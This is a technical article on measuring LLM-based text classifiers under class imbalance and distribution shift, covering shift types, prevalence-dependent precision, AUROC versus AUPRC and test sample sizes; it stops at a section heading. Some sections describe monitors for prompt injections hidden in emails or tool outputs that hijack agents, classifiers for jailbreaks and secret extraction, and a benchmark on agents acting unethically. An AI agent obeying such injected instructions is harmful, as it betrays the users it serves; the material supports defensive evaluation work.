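# LLM-based text classifiers under class imbalance and distribution shift

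## LLM-based text classifiers and how their data change

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of classes. Spam filters are a familiar example. Other classifiers route customer messages to departments, screen social media posts, or check whether a chatbot request seeks help with a cyberattack. Many newer classifiers are built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Because the LLM already captures grammar, paraphrase and much general knowledge, a classifier built on it needs few labelled examples, and sometimes none.

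Developers tune and test a classifier on one collection of texts, the source data, and then use it on another, the target data. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Near-perfect results on the source data may not hold on the target data, especially when a class is rare, its frequency changes, or the texts come from somewhere new.

### From a text to a score to a label

Most classifiers first compute a score for each class, ideally the probability that the text belongs to it, and then apply a decision rule that turns the scores into a label. The rule usually chooses the class with the highest score when there are many classes, and compares the score of the class of interest with a threshold when there are two.

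A prompted classifier is an LLM that gets the labels in its prompt and no training on the task. In the simplest version, the model writes an answer and code extracts the label from it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) classify cyberattack requests this way in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They append the user's request to a fixed detection prompt, send the combined text to a Gemini model and parse the reply. This produces a decision without a score, so there is no threshold to raise when false alarms become too frequent.

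Getting a score takes more work. One way is to ask the LLM the same question many times with random sampling. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), an LLM answers "yes" on 70 of 100 runs when asked whether an email is spam, which gives a score of 0.7. Even with 100 runs for one email, sampling noise leaves a standard error of nearly 0.05.

Another method, which takes less compute, is to read the probabilities that the model computes before it picks a token. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to find conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. They gave the model each conversation with two possible continuations, one for high-stakes and one for low-stakes, and computed their log-likelihoods, a and b. The score is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). This is the two-class case of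 the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one.

A score of this kind depends on the prompt as well as the text. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) lists the values that a Llama 3.1 model gave to the labels "negative" and "positive" on SST2, a set of movie reviews. The values were 0.006 and 0.019 under a minimal prompt, and 0.228 and 0.298 under a prompt with instructions. When each pair is rescaled to sum to one, the share of "positive" is about 75% under the minimal prompt and 57% under the prompt with instructions.

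Some recent products return the probabilities directly. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines a typed decision model as one that takes a state, a question and a set of options in words, and outputs a probability for every option in a single pass. It counts here as a prompted classifier because its options are given as text and it has not been trained on the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* presents these probabilities as calibrated by design, but the measurements below don't support a claim that strong.

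A fine-tuned classifier starts from the same kind of model, but developers adjust its weights on labelled examples of the task. McKenzie and colleagues replaced the last layer, which normally produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, with a linear layer for the classes, and then trained the whole network. If h is the vector that the network computes for a text, class k gets the number w(k)·h + b(k), where w(k) and b(k) are learned, and a softmax turns these numbers into class scores. Fine-tuning does not require training every weight. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) kept Qwen3.5-4B fixed and trained only a small set of added weights. They read the scores from the letters that stood for the options, as they did for the untrained version.

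A probe leaves the LLM as it is. While a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a small classifier that developers train on these vectors. In the simplest design, which Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline, one takes the activations from a middle layer, averages them over all tokens to get a vector h, and computes

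score = σ(w·h + b),

where w and b are learned and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score above a threshold τ triggers the flag. If a company already runs the LLM to answer the user, the activations are there for free, and McKenzie and colleagues put the saving over a separate LLM monitor at six orders of magnitude. Google now uses misuse probes in versions of Gemini that serve the public.

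### What can differ between source and target

Let x be a text and y its correct class. The source data follow some joint distribution p(x, y), the probability that the next item is text x with class y, and the target data follow another, q(x, y). Each joint distribution splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x | y) = p(x) p(y | x).

Here p(y) is the class prior, the frequencies of the classes. p(x | y) is the distribution of texts within a class, and p(x) is the overall distribution of texts. The posterior, p(y | x), is the probability of a class given the text, which a classifier's score estimates. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, group the kinds of shift by which of these four distributions change.

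Under label shift the class frequencies change while the text within each class stays the same. Iqbal and colleagues use the example of a bank that sorts incoming messages. Normally one message in ten is a complaint. After a service outage it is four in ten, but complaints still read like complaints and balance enquiries like balance enquiries. (Other papers call this prior probability shift, target shift or prevalence shift.)

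Covariate shift is a change in the texts a classifier receives, while the correct label for any given text stays the same. For example, a company might train a sentiment classifier on posts from one social platform and use it on another. The posts differ, but *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) assumes that a given post likely expresses the same sentiment on both. A change in length alone can be a covariate shift, as when Twitter doubled its limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017. Kramár and colleagues saw the same problem on a larger scale when probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A probe that averages over tokens can miss a harmful request of 100 tokens in a document of 10,000 because the request makes up only one hundredth of the average. In other cases, a classifier does badly on new texts because it has learned a shortcut, a feature such as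 one dataset's formatting that predicts the label only in the training data.

Under concept shift, the correct label for a text changes even though the text stays the same. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform RedNote and graded them on four levels of risk for stirring up hostility between men and women. After a policy change, 10,000 of the posts had a different label. A classifier that matched the old policy perfectly would have been right on 80% of the posts under the new one. Adapting a trained classifier often means retraining it, so Lu and colleagues instead keep their models fixed and edit the labels in a library of past cases. Both approaches require someone to supply the new labels, because nothing in the incoming text reveals the change.

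| Kind of shift | Class frequencies | Text within each class | Overall mix of texts | Class given the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | change | same | changes | changes |
| Covariate shift | may change | changes | changes | same |
| Concept shift | change | changes | same | changes |

The last entry for label shift reflects the fact that the probability of a class given a text (the posterior) can change even when the class definitions do not, because some texts are ambiguous. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, give the example of a cough, which is normally weak evidence of pneumonia but becomes much stronger evidence during an epidemic, although pneumonia produces the same symptoms as before. Similarly, how strongly a curt message to the bank about a failed payment indicates a class depends on how common that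 class is. If every text determined its class with certainty, the posterior would always be 0 or 1, and a change in class frequencies would not affect it. González and colleagues point out that such a change would then fit the usual definitions of both label shift and covariate shift. To distinguish them, they add the condition in the table that text within a class changes under covariate shift.

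Class imbalance is separate from all of these. It means that some classes are much more common than others, and it can occur in the training data, in use, or in both. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker describe medical researchers who train a model on equal numbers of sick and healthy people, then apply it to a population in which the disease has a quite different frequency. McKenzie and colleagues likewise made their test sets half high-stakes and half low-stakes, a mix that few real services would see. Imbalanced training data give the classifier few examples of the rare class to learn from, and when a class is rare in use, false alarms can far outnumber true ones even if the false-alarm rate is low. Both problems can occur without any shift if the class is equally rare in training and in use.

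### The basic measures

Suppose the bank's classifier flags 80% of complaints and wrongly flags 5% of other messages. The table shows 1,000 messages before the outage and 1,000 after it, assuming pure label shift and no change to the classifier or its threshold. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Complaints, before | Other messages, before | Complaints, after | Other messages, after |
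|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 320 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 80 | 570 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 400 | 600 |

Recall, the share of positives that the classifier flags, is 80% both before the shift (80/100) and after it (320/400). The false-positive rate, the share of negatives that it flags, stays at 5%. Lipton and colleagues prove that neither rate changes for any fixed classifier under label shift, because the prediction depends on the class only through the text, and the distribution of text within each class stays the same.

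Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly positive. It rises from 80/125, or 64%, to 320/350, or 91%, though the classifier has not improved. Accuracy, the share of all messages with the right label, falls from 93.5% to 89%.

Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, each the harmonic mean of precision and recall for that class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Before the outage, F1 is 0.71 for complaints and 0.96 for other messages, so macro-F1 is 0.84. Afterwards, the two scores are 0.85 and 0.91, and macro-F1 is 0.88. Macro-F1 has therefore gone up while another common summary has gone down. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) shows that accuracy, precision and macro-F1 all depend on prevalence, the share of items in the class of interest, but recall does not. He also warns that the name macro-F1 is used for a second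 formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes before taking their harmonic mean, and that the two formulas can give results that differ by as much as 0.5.

AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive above a random negative, so it needs no threshold. It is 0.5 for a classifier that guesses and 1 for one that ranks every positive above every negative. Because it compares one item from each class, it does not depend on prevalence. A classifier with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a strict threshold. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.91, but their best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%.

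None of these measures tests whether a score of 0.9 really means 90%. Calibration error does. One sorts the items into bins by the classifier's confidence, which is the score of the class it picked, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there:

calibration error = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Iqbal and colleagues computed calibration error with 15 bins for several models, including Jev, a commercial typed decision model that its vendor describes as calibrated. On HateXplain, a dataset of hateful and offensive posts, Jev had a confidence of at least 0.9 on 45.5% of the test items but was right on only 67.4% of those, more than 22 points below its confidence. González and colleagues note that a classifier cannot in general be well calibrated for two samples that differ by label shift, because the true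 posterior differs between them.

### Updating a score when the class frequencies change

If label shift is the only change, though, one can work out what the new posterior should be. The derivation, as Saerens and colleagues set it out, applies Bayes' theorem twice. For the source data,

p(x | y) = p(y | x) p(x) / p(y),

and for the target data,

q(x | y) = q(y | x) q(x) / q(y).

Under label shift the two left-hand sides are equal. Setting the right-hand sides equal and solving for the new posterior gives

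q(y | x) = p(y | x) × [q(y) / p(y)] × [p(x) / q(x)].

The last bracket is the same for every class, so it cancels when the posteriors are rescaled to sum to one. This gives the prior-ratio rule, in which each class's new posterior is proportional to its old posterior multiplied by the ratio of its new prior to its old prior.

The bank's classifier gave one message a score of 0.30 for "complaint", below the threshold of 0.5, so it counted as something else. Complaints have since gone from 10% to 40% of messages, so their prior ratio is 0.40/0.10 = 4, and the ratio for all other messages is 0.60/0.90 = 2/3. Multiplying the original scores by these ratios gives 0.30 × 4 = 1.20 for "complaint" and 0.70 × 2/3 = 0.467 for everything else. Dividing the first product by the sum of both gives 1.20/1.667 = 0.72, so the message should now get the label "complaint".

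The shift multiplies every message's odds of being a complaint by six. Instead of correcting the scores, the bank could get the same decisions by lowering its threshold from 0.5 to 1/7, about 0.14. The order of the messages and the AUROC stay the same, but the shift changes how far a confident score can be trusted. Suppose the bank passes a message to a human whenever the classifier is less than 90% confident. Before the outage, a message with a complaint score of 0.05 went through automatically as "other" with 95% confidence. After the outage, its complaint score should be 0.24, so the confidence in "other" is only 76% and a person should read it.

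The rule also covers classifiers trained on artificially balanced data. If half the training examples were complaints but only a tenth of real messages are, a score of 0.90 should be lowered to 0.50. Saerens and colleagues tested this kind of correction on synthetic numerical data, using a small neural network trained on two equally frequent classes. Correcting with the true frequencies raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% when the first class made up 10% of the test data, and from 88.5% to 92.0% when it made up 90%. At 50%, no correction was needed and accuracy stayed at 87.0%. Outside an experiment, the new frequencies are usually unknown and must be estimated. The training frequencies can be missing too, since a prompted classifier has no training set to take them from.

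The rule fails if the text within a class changes along with the class frequencies, and an outage would very likely change it. Iqbal and colleagues held the text within each class fixed by resampling labelled test sets, and they say that real deployments may change more. Suppose outages made up 5% of complaints before and make up 75% now, while all other complaints, including those about fees, grew only from 9.5% of all messages to 10%. Take two messages that each scored 0.30, one because it resembled a fee complaint and the other because it resembled an outage complaint. The first should move to about 0.40 and keep its old label, and the second should move to about 0.97, but the rule would move both to 0.72. González and colleagues call this local covariate shift and observe that it would reduce to label shift if the hidden subclasses had their own labels. A bank that can afford the labelling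 might therefore use finer classes.

The rule also fails when scores are miscalibrated. If only 10% of the messages scored at 0.30 were complaints before the outage, the correct probability afterwards is 0.40, and again the label should not flip. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, consider any adjustment of badly estimated posteriors unjustified. The practical effect seems to depend heavily on the task. For the models that Iqbal and colleagues used without task training, calibration error was at most 0.020 on CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, but between 0.214 and 0.340 on HateXplain. Jev also gave the correct class a probability of exactly zero on 0.4% to 7% of test items, depending on the dataset, and multiplying by a ratio of priors leaves a zero unchanged.

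## Measuring a classifier when one class is rare

When one class is rare, a classifier can reach high accuracy by ignoring it. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) give the standard example in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*. If 1% of items are positive, a classifier that always answers "negative" is right 99% of the time but finds none of the positive items.

When one class is rare, accuracy can rank a useful classifier below one that flags nothing. Suppose 2% of items are positive, and a classifier finds 77% of them while wrongly flagging 19% of the negatives. Its accuracy is about 81%, whereas a classifier that flags nothing scores 98%.

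Whether the 81% classifier is worth running depends on what happens to its flags. Precision matters a great deal if a person has to read each flag or if a flag blocks a user. False alarms take up reviewers' time, and Bulgakov and Turchin add that tired reviewers may start to ignore true alarms too.

### How prevalence sets precision

Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Among N items there are πN positives, of which the classifier flags RπN. There are (1 − π)N negatives, of which it flags F(1 − π)N. Dividing the true flags by all the flags cancels N:

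precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Dividing true flags by false flags instead separates the part that comes from the world from the part that comes from the classifier:

true flags / false flags = [π / (1 − π)] × (R / F).

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) covers the reverse calculation, how large R/F must be for a given precision. The paper is about tools that predict violent offences by defendants awaiting trial, but the same arithmetic applies to text classifiers.

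| Prevalence | R/F needed for 25% precision | for 50% | for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 171 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 441 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 891 |

The best probe from McKenzie and colleagues has a recall of 43% at a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags high-stakes conversations at 43 times the rate of other conversations. If 2% of conversations were high-stakes, slightly more than half of its flags would still be wrong.

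Pollanen proves that any transformation of the scores that keeps their order leaves R/F unchanged at the matching threshold. This result applies to the prior-ratio rule for two classes. A stricter threshold usually raises R/F but lowers recall.

### Detecting hijacked agents

An AI agent is an LLM that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a mail client or a payment service. An attacker can hide instructions in a tool's output, such as an email, and the agent may follow them. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) tested classifiers that read the record of a finished session and decide whether to send it to an analyst.

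One of their detectors was a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Its inputs were how often the agent had called each tool and ten other features, such as the length of the session. They trained it on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions, and set the threshold so that the detector flagged 80% of the attacked training sessions. On 831 attacked and 825 harmless test sessions, it had an AUROC of 0.879, a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192.

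On balanced data, those rates give a precision of 0.771 / (0.771 + 0.192), or about 0.80. If 2% of 1,000 sessions are attacked, the detector flags about 15 of the 20 attacked sessions and about 188 of the 980 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.076. An analyst would read about twelve false alerts for every true one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, precision would be 0.004.

Better ranking raised precision, but it stayed low. A small neural network that read the sequence of tool calls had an AUROC of 0.936 and flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions, which gave it a precision of 0.238 at 2% prevalence. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompted classifier that asks an LLM whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set. With Llama 3.3 70B and the decision rule released with the prompt, it caught 84.7% of attacked sessions but flagged 22.1% of harmless ones, for a precision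 of 0.073 at the same prevalence.

Published test sets would not have revealed this. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of such detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16.5% to 86.3% of the test sets that contained both classes. None of the evaluations varied that share. The logistic regression would have a precision of 0.44 at the low end and 0.96 at the high end. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed some studies, but 16.5% is so far above 2% that a few more studies would hardly change the conclusion.

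Precision depends on the mix of negatives in the test set as well as on prevalence, because that mix changes the false-positive rate. AgentDrift has ordinary harmless sessions and hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that resemble attacked ones. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. With attacks held at 2% of sessions, its precision was 0.117 against ordinary sessions alone, 0.076 when 27% of the negatives were hard, and 0.039 against hard negatives alone.

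That is a threefold range with the same detector, threshold and prevalence. The formula doesn't account for this variation because it treats F as a constant. A change in the mix of negatives changes the text within the negative class, so it is not label shift and requires measuring F again.

### Checking citations

LLMs sometimes invent references, and academic conferences have begun to screen submissions for them. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries to test the screening programs. The valid entries come from DBLP, a computer science bibliography. Most of the others are real entries with altered fields, such as a swapped author list or a title that is one word off, or references that an LLM made up.

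On the main split, where 54% of entries were hallucinated, GPT-5.1 had a recall of 0.837 and a false-positive rate of 0.411 when prompted to judge each entry without looking anything up. These rates give a precision of about 71% on the benchmark. If only 2% of entries were hallucinated, the same rates would give a precision of 4.0%, and about 24 of every 25 flags would be false accusations against an author.

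The 2% base rate is an assumption and may be too high. A GPTZero audit found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1.1%. The share of individual references that are fabricated must be far lower, because each paper has many references. However, the audit may have missed some fabrications, and the rate could be higher in rejected submissions. At a base rate of 0.5%, precision would be 1.0% for GPT-5.1 and 2.9% for Claude Opus 4.7.

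Kim and colleagues note that prevalence changes every verifier's precision but not the verifiers' ranking, which depends on the ratio of recall to false-positive rate (R/F). A low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee a high rank. The verifier with the lowest rate, 4.3%, only checked whether an entry's digital identifier existed, and it caught 22% of hallucinated entries. At 2% prevalence, its precision was 9.4%, below the 10.7% of Opus 4.7, which flagged valid entries more than three times as often.

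Higher recall does not necessarily mean that more of the flags are correct. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search three bibliographic databases, its recall rose to 0.967 and its false-positive rate to 0.478, which leaves precision at 4.0%. The model tended to flag an entry if any one database had no match, but real papers are often missing from one of them. Without the databases, GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of valid entries for papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them newer than its training data. Its recall also rose on these papers, but only because it flagged nearly every entry.

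A two-stage design did much better. A rule-based checker handled the clear entries and passed the uncertain ones to an LLM with database access. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, recall was 0.990 and the false-positive rate was 0.037, which gives a precision of about 35% at 2% prevalence. However, Kim and colleagues developed the checker alongside the benchmark, and they treat this result as an upper bound.

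### F1 and macro-F1

F1 and macro-F1 change with prevalence, as precision does, but unlike precision, they can also rank the classifiers in a different order when prevalence changes. The table shows macro-F1 for three of the HALLMARK verifiers at the benchmark's own prevalence and at 2%, calculated from each verifier's recall and false-positive rate. The last row is for a program that flags nothing.

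| | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Macro-F1 at 54% | Macro-F1 at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 10.7% | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 4.0% | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 16.3% | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | none | 0.31 | 0.49 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro moves from last of the three models to first, and GPT-5.1 ranks below the program that does nothing. That program gets an F1 of 0.99 on valid entries and 0 on hallucinated ones, and averaging the two scores hides the zero. With only two classes, macro-F1 therefore protects less against ignoring the rare class than its name suggests. It makes more sense with many classes that all matter, such as customer intents, but readers still need the F1 of each rare class.

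A similar reversal appears in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether LLMs can predict from an agent's early steps that it will end up acting unethically. On balanced data, Gemma3-27B had a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 (0.839 against 0.815). But at a prevalence of 8%, Gemma's precision was 0.349 and GPT-5.4's was 1.000. GPT-5.4 also missed 31% of the unethical cases, while Gemma missed only 14%, so which model is better depends on how harmful a miss is. The 8% figure is an estimate of the share of user queries that are malicious, and agents may misbehave at quite a different rate.

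Opitz surveyed shared tasks, competitions in which many teams submit systems for the same problem, and found that organisers often chose measures such as macro-F1 without a convincing argument. Because the order above flips so easily, some of the resulting rankings may reflect the class mix more than the quality of the systems.

### The argument over precision-recall curves

A ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and AUPRC is the area under it. The usual way to compute AUPRC is average precision, the mean of the precision values at each positive example in the ranking.

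Precision-recall curves are recommended over ROC curves for imbalanced data because precision compares false positives with true positives. The false-positive rate, which ROC curves plot, divides false positives by all the negatives, so when negatives are plentiful, 188 false alerts can raise it only slightly. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots of imbalanced data can therefore mislead readers about how reliable a classifier is. The advice to use precision-recall curves remains common, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) repeats it.

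McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, object to a stronger claim that has grown out of this advice, namely that AUPRC is the better measure for comparing models whenever classes are imbalanced. They prove that the two areas can be written as

AUROC = 1 − average of F(t),

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(t) / A(t).

Both averages run over the scores t of the positives. F(t) is the false-positive rate at threshold t, and A(t) is the share of all items that score above t. AUPRC differs from AUROC only in the constant 1 − π and the division by A(t). Because A(t) is small near the top of the ranking, AUPRC gives mistakes there much more weight than mistakes lower down, while AUROC weights all mistakes equally.

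A small example shows the size of the effect. If a classifier ranks ten items and the only two positives are in places 2 and 10, AUROC is 0.44 and average precision is 0.35. Moving the first positive from place 2 to place 1 raises AUROC to 0.50 and average precision to 0.60. Moving the second from place 10 to place 9 instead also raises AUROC to 0.50, but average precision rises only to 0.36.

The choice between AUPRC and AUROC depends on the task, and McDermott and colleagues argue that class imbalance does not determine it. If reviewers can only read the top few alerts, mistakes at the top of the ranking matter most, so AUPRC fits. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when missing a positive is the more serious error, as in cancer screening, because the lower part of the ranking then matters more. They also recommend it when nobody yet knows how the classifier will be used.

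They also found that optimizing for AUPRC can be unfair, because it tends to favor the group of items in which positives are more common. In a simulation with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, repeatedly picking the change that most improved AUPRC made the ranking within the 1% group worse. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence and clearer where prevalence differed more. Those datasets were tabular, but a text moderation classifier would face the same situation if abuse were five times as common in one language as in another.

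The default seems to owe much to habit. McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that state it. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that do not make the claim.

The objection is convincing about how to choose between models, but it does not make an AUROC of 0.879 any more informative about the analyst's twelve false alerts. McDermott and colleagues accept that a high AUROC can give the wrong impression. It is easy to report both areas, but once a classifier has a threshold, its recall and false-positive rate at that threshold are more useful than either area.

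### Reweighting to a stated prevalence

AUPRC has a further drawback. A classifier that scores at random has an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence, about 0.02 at 2% and 0.5 on balanced data, so values from test sets with different mixes are not comparable. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, fix this by computing precision as if the test set had a chosen prevalence π₀:

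reweighted precision = TP / (TP + k × FP), where k = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)].

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, and π is the prevalence in the test set. If the test set is balanced and π₀ is 2%, k is 49, so each false positive counts 49 times. Using this precision at every point on the curve gives a reweighted AUPRC, and F1 can be reweighted the same way. For the logistic regression on AgentDrift, Abbasi and colleagues report a reweighted AUPRC of 0.523 at 10% prevalence, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%.

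The choice of π₀ can change how models rank. Siblini and colleagues compared how different measures ranked 30 models on each of 614 problems. Most of the problems were fairly balanced, and on those the rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.81 between any two measures. On the four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, the best model often depended on the measure. Setting π₀ to 0.5 on those four made the reweighted measures rank models more like AUROC than like the original precision-based measures. Four datasets are not many, but this result is expected from the formula, since false positives lose almost all their weight at π₀ = 0.5. The sensible choice of π₀ is the prevalence expected in use, or several values if that is uncertain.

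### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Another option is to report recall at a fixed, low false-positive rate, often 1%. Like AUROC, this measure does not depend on prevalence, but it covers only the part of the ROC curve that a cautious user would choose. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, uses it as the main measure because a false positive there can mean a false accusation. Another reason is that detectors can have a respectable AUROC but almost no recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

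The chosen false-positive rate has to suit the prevalence. At 2% prevalence and a false-positive rate of 1%, precision is at most 67%, even with perfect recall.

A classifier's false positive rate may also differ from the rate its developer aimed for. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) applied a detector called Binoculars to peer reviews from the ICLR conference, with a threshold chosen on a separate set of ICLR reviews to flag 0.1% of human-written ones. It flagged 0.8%. Its recall was 23.4% for reviews by a GPT model and 98.9% for reviews by a Llama model, so its performance also depended heavily on which model wrote the reviews. If 2% of reviews came from the GPT model and the rest from people, precision would be 83% at the intended false positive rate and 37% at the actual rate.

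### How many positives the test needs

The obvious way to test a classifier for real use is to label a random sample of real items. At 2% prevalence, 1,000 random items contain about 20 positives, though the number could easily be 12 or 28 by chance. If the classifier finds 16 of 20, its recall is 80% with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, which is about 18 points. The false-positive rate is measured on the other 980 items, so it is uncertain by about 3 points at most.

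The 18 points are approximate, because the usual formula assumes a normal distribution. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For 16 out of 20, the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from 58% to 92%. When the classifier finds all 20, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval goes down to 84%. The usual formula does not apply to F1, because F1 is not a simple average over items.

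A better plan is to sample each class separately, because recall depends only on positives and the false-positive rate only on negatives. Drawing 500 of each, for example, brings the uncertainty in a recall of 80% down to 3.5 points. The precision formula then combines the two rates at any chosen prevalence. With 831 attacked and 825 harmless sessions, Abbasi and colleagues could put the precision of 0.076 between 0.067 and 0.088. In an earlier version of the study, they instead discarded positives until attacks made up 2% of the test set, and an interval for the same detector was 2.46 times wider. With 825 negatives, that method leaves only about 17 positives.

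Measuring a very low false-positive rate also requires many negatives. One of the detectors, which read the full text of each session, flagged none of the 825 harmless sessions. Its true false-positive rate could still be 0.4%, and its precision therefore as low as 0.77 at 2% prevalence.

At 2% prevalence, finding 500 positives by random labelling would take about 25,000 items. Writing or generating positives takes less work, but they may be easier or harder to detect than real ones. Positives found by the classifier can't be used to estimate its recall, because they leave out the ones it misses.

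One compromise is to label more of the real items the classifier flagged and fewer of the rest, then weight each group by its true size. For the logistic regression at 2% prevalence, 500 flagged sessions would include about 38 attacked ones, enough to estimate precision to within 2 or 3 points. But 500 unflagged sessions would include only about 3 attacked ones, too few to estimate recall precisely.

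Importance sampling gives each item its own chance of being drawn, higher where a label should be most informative, and divides each item's result by that chance before adding up the results. According to *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), experts generally consider it better than sampling by groups at reducing the error for a given number of labels. The estimate can still be inaccurate if the classifier gives some positives very low scores, because a single such item in the sample then gets a very large weight.

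### What to report

Abbasi and colleagues close with recommendations for evaluating detectors of hijacked agents, and several of them apply to any classifier for a rare class. Together with the problems above, they suggest that a report should state:

- the number of positives and negatives in the test set, and where each came from;
- the threshold and the data used to set it, with the recall and false-positive rate that resulted;
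- the false-positive rate for each kind of negative, and the recall for each kind of positive;
- the precision at several plausible prevalences, with the reason for choosing them;
- an interval for each figure, and the method behind it;
- AUROC and a reweighted AUPRC if the aim is to compare models, and the exact formula for any macro-F1.

With a threshold set to flag 80% of attacked training sessions, the logistic regression detector flagged 77.1% of 831 attacked test sessions and 19.2% of 825 harmless ones (11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives). If harmless sessions in deployment have the same mix of ordinary sessions and hard negatives, its precision would be 0.31 when 10% of sessions are attacked, 0.076 at 2% and 0.039 at 1%.

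## Testing on data sources left out of training

Developers often pool several public datasets to build a text classifier, because no single dataset covers everything they want to detect. They shuffle the pool, train on most of it and test on the rest. Every dataset then has texts in both the training and test sets, so the test doesn't measure how well the classifier works on sources left out of training.

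In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much worse classifiers that detect attacks on LLMs perform on datasets left out of training. The attacks include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks that use tactics such as role play to get around a model's safety training, injections often hidden in emails or documents, and attempts to extract secrets such as passwords. Fomin pooled 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and trained probes on the activations of four LLMs. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but 0.912 when each dataset in turn was left out of training and used only for testing.

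### How a random split gives away the source

Datasets differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the label, and a classifier can learn any of these differences as a shortcut. For example, one dataset consists of office emails, another consists of general knowledge questions, and a third opens every prompt with the same instruction to protect a password.

Let d be the dataset that a text comes from. The probability of class y for text x is then

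p(y | x) = Σ p(d | x) × p(y | x, d),

where the sum runs over all datasets. The first factor is the probability that the text comes from dataset d, and the second is the probability of the class within that dataset. If d contains only malicious prompts, the second factor is 1 for the malicious class, whatever the text is. Recognising the dataset then settles the label.

After two datasets that shared a system prompt were merged, Fomin had 17 datasets. Six contained only malicious prompts, five contained only benign ones, and six contained both. The 11 single-class datasets held 61% of all prompts.

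Given the sizes and class shares of the 17 datasets, a rule that scores each prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in its source dataset would label 90% of the prompts correctly and have an AUROC of 0.97. That AUROC is higher than the probe's 0.912 on left-out datasets, even though the rule can't distinguish attacks from benign prompts within a dataset.

The classes are almost balanced in the pool as a whole, so a routine check of class frequencies would miss the imbalance within the sources. That imbalance only hurts performance once the source changes.

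For example, the probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the Enron emails, a benign set of office mail, when it had trained on other emails from the same collection, and 17.4% when it had not. Without Enron, much of the email in the training data came from LLMail and BIPIA, two collections of injection attacks in which 100% and 95% of the prompts are malicious. The probe may well have learned to associate the email format with attacks, though Fomin did not test that explanation. If a company screened its mail with a recall of 70% and 2% of messages were malicious, precision would be 64% at a false-positive rate of 0.8% and 8% at a rate of 17.4%.

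### The leave-one-dataset-out procedure

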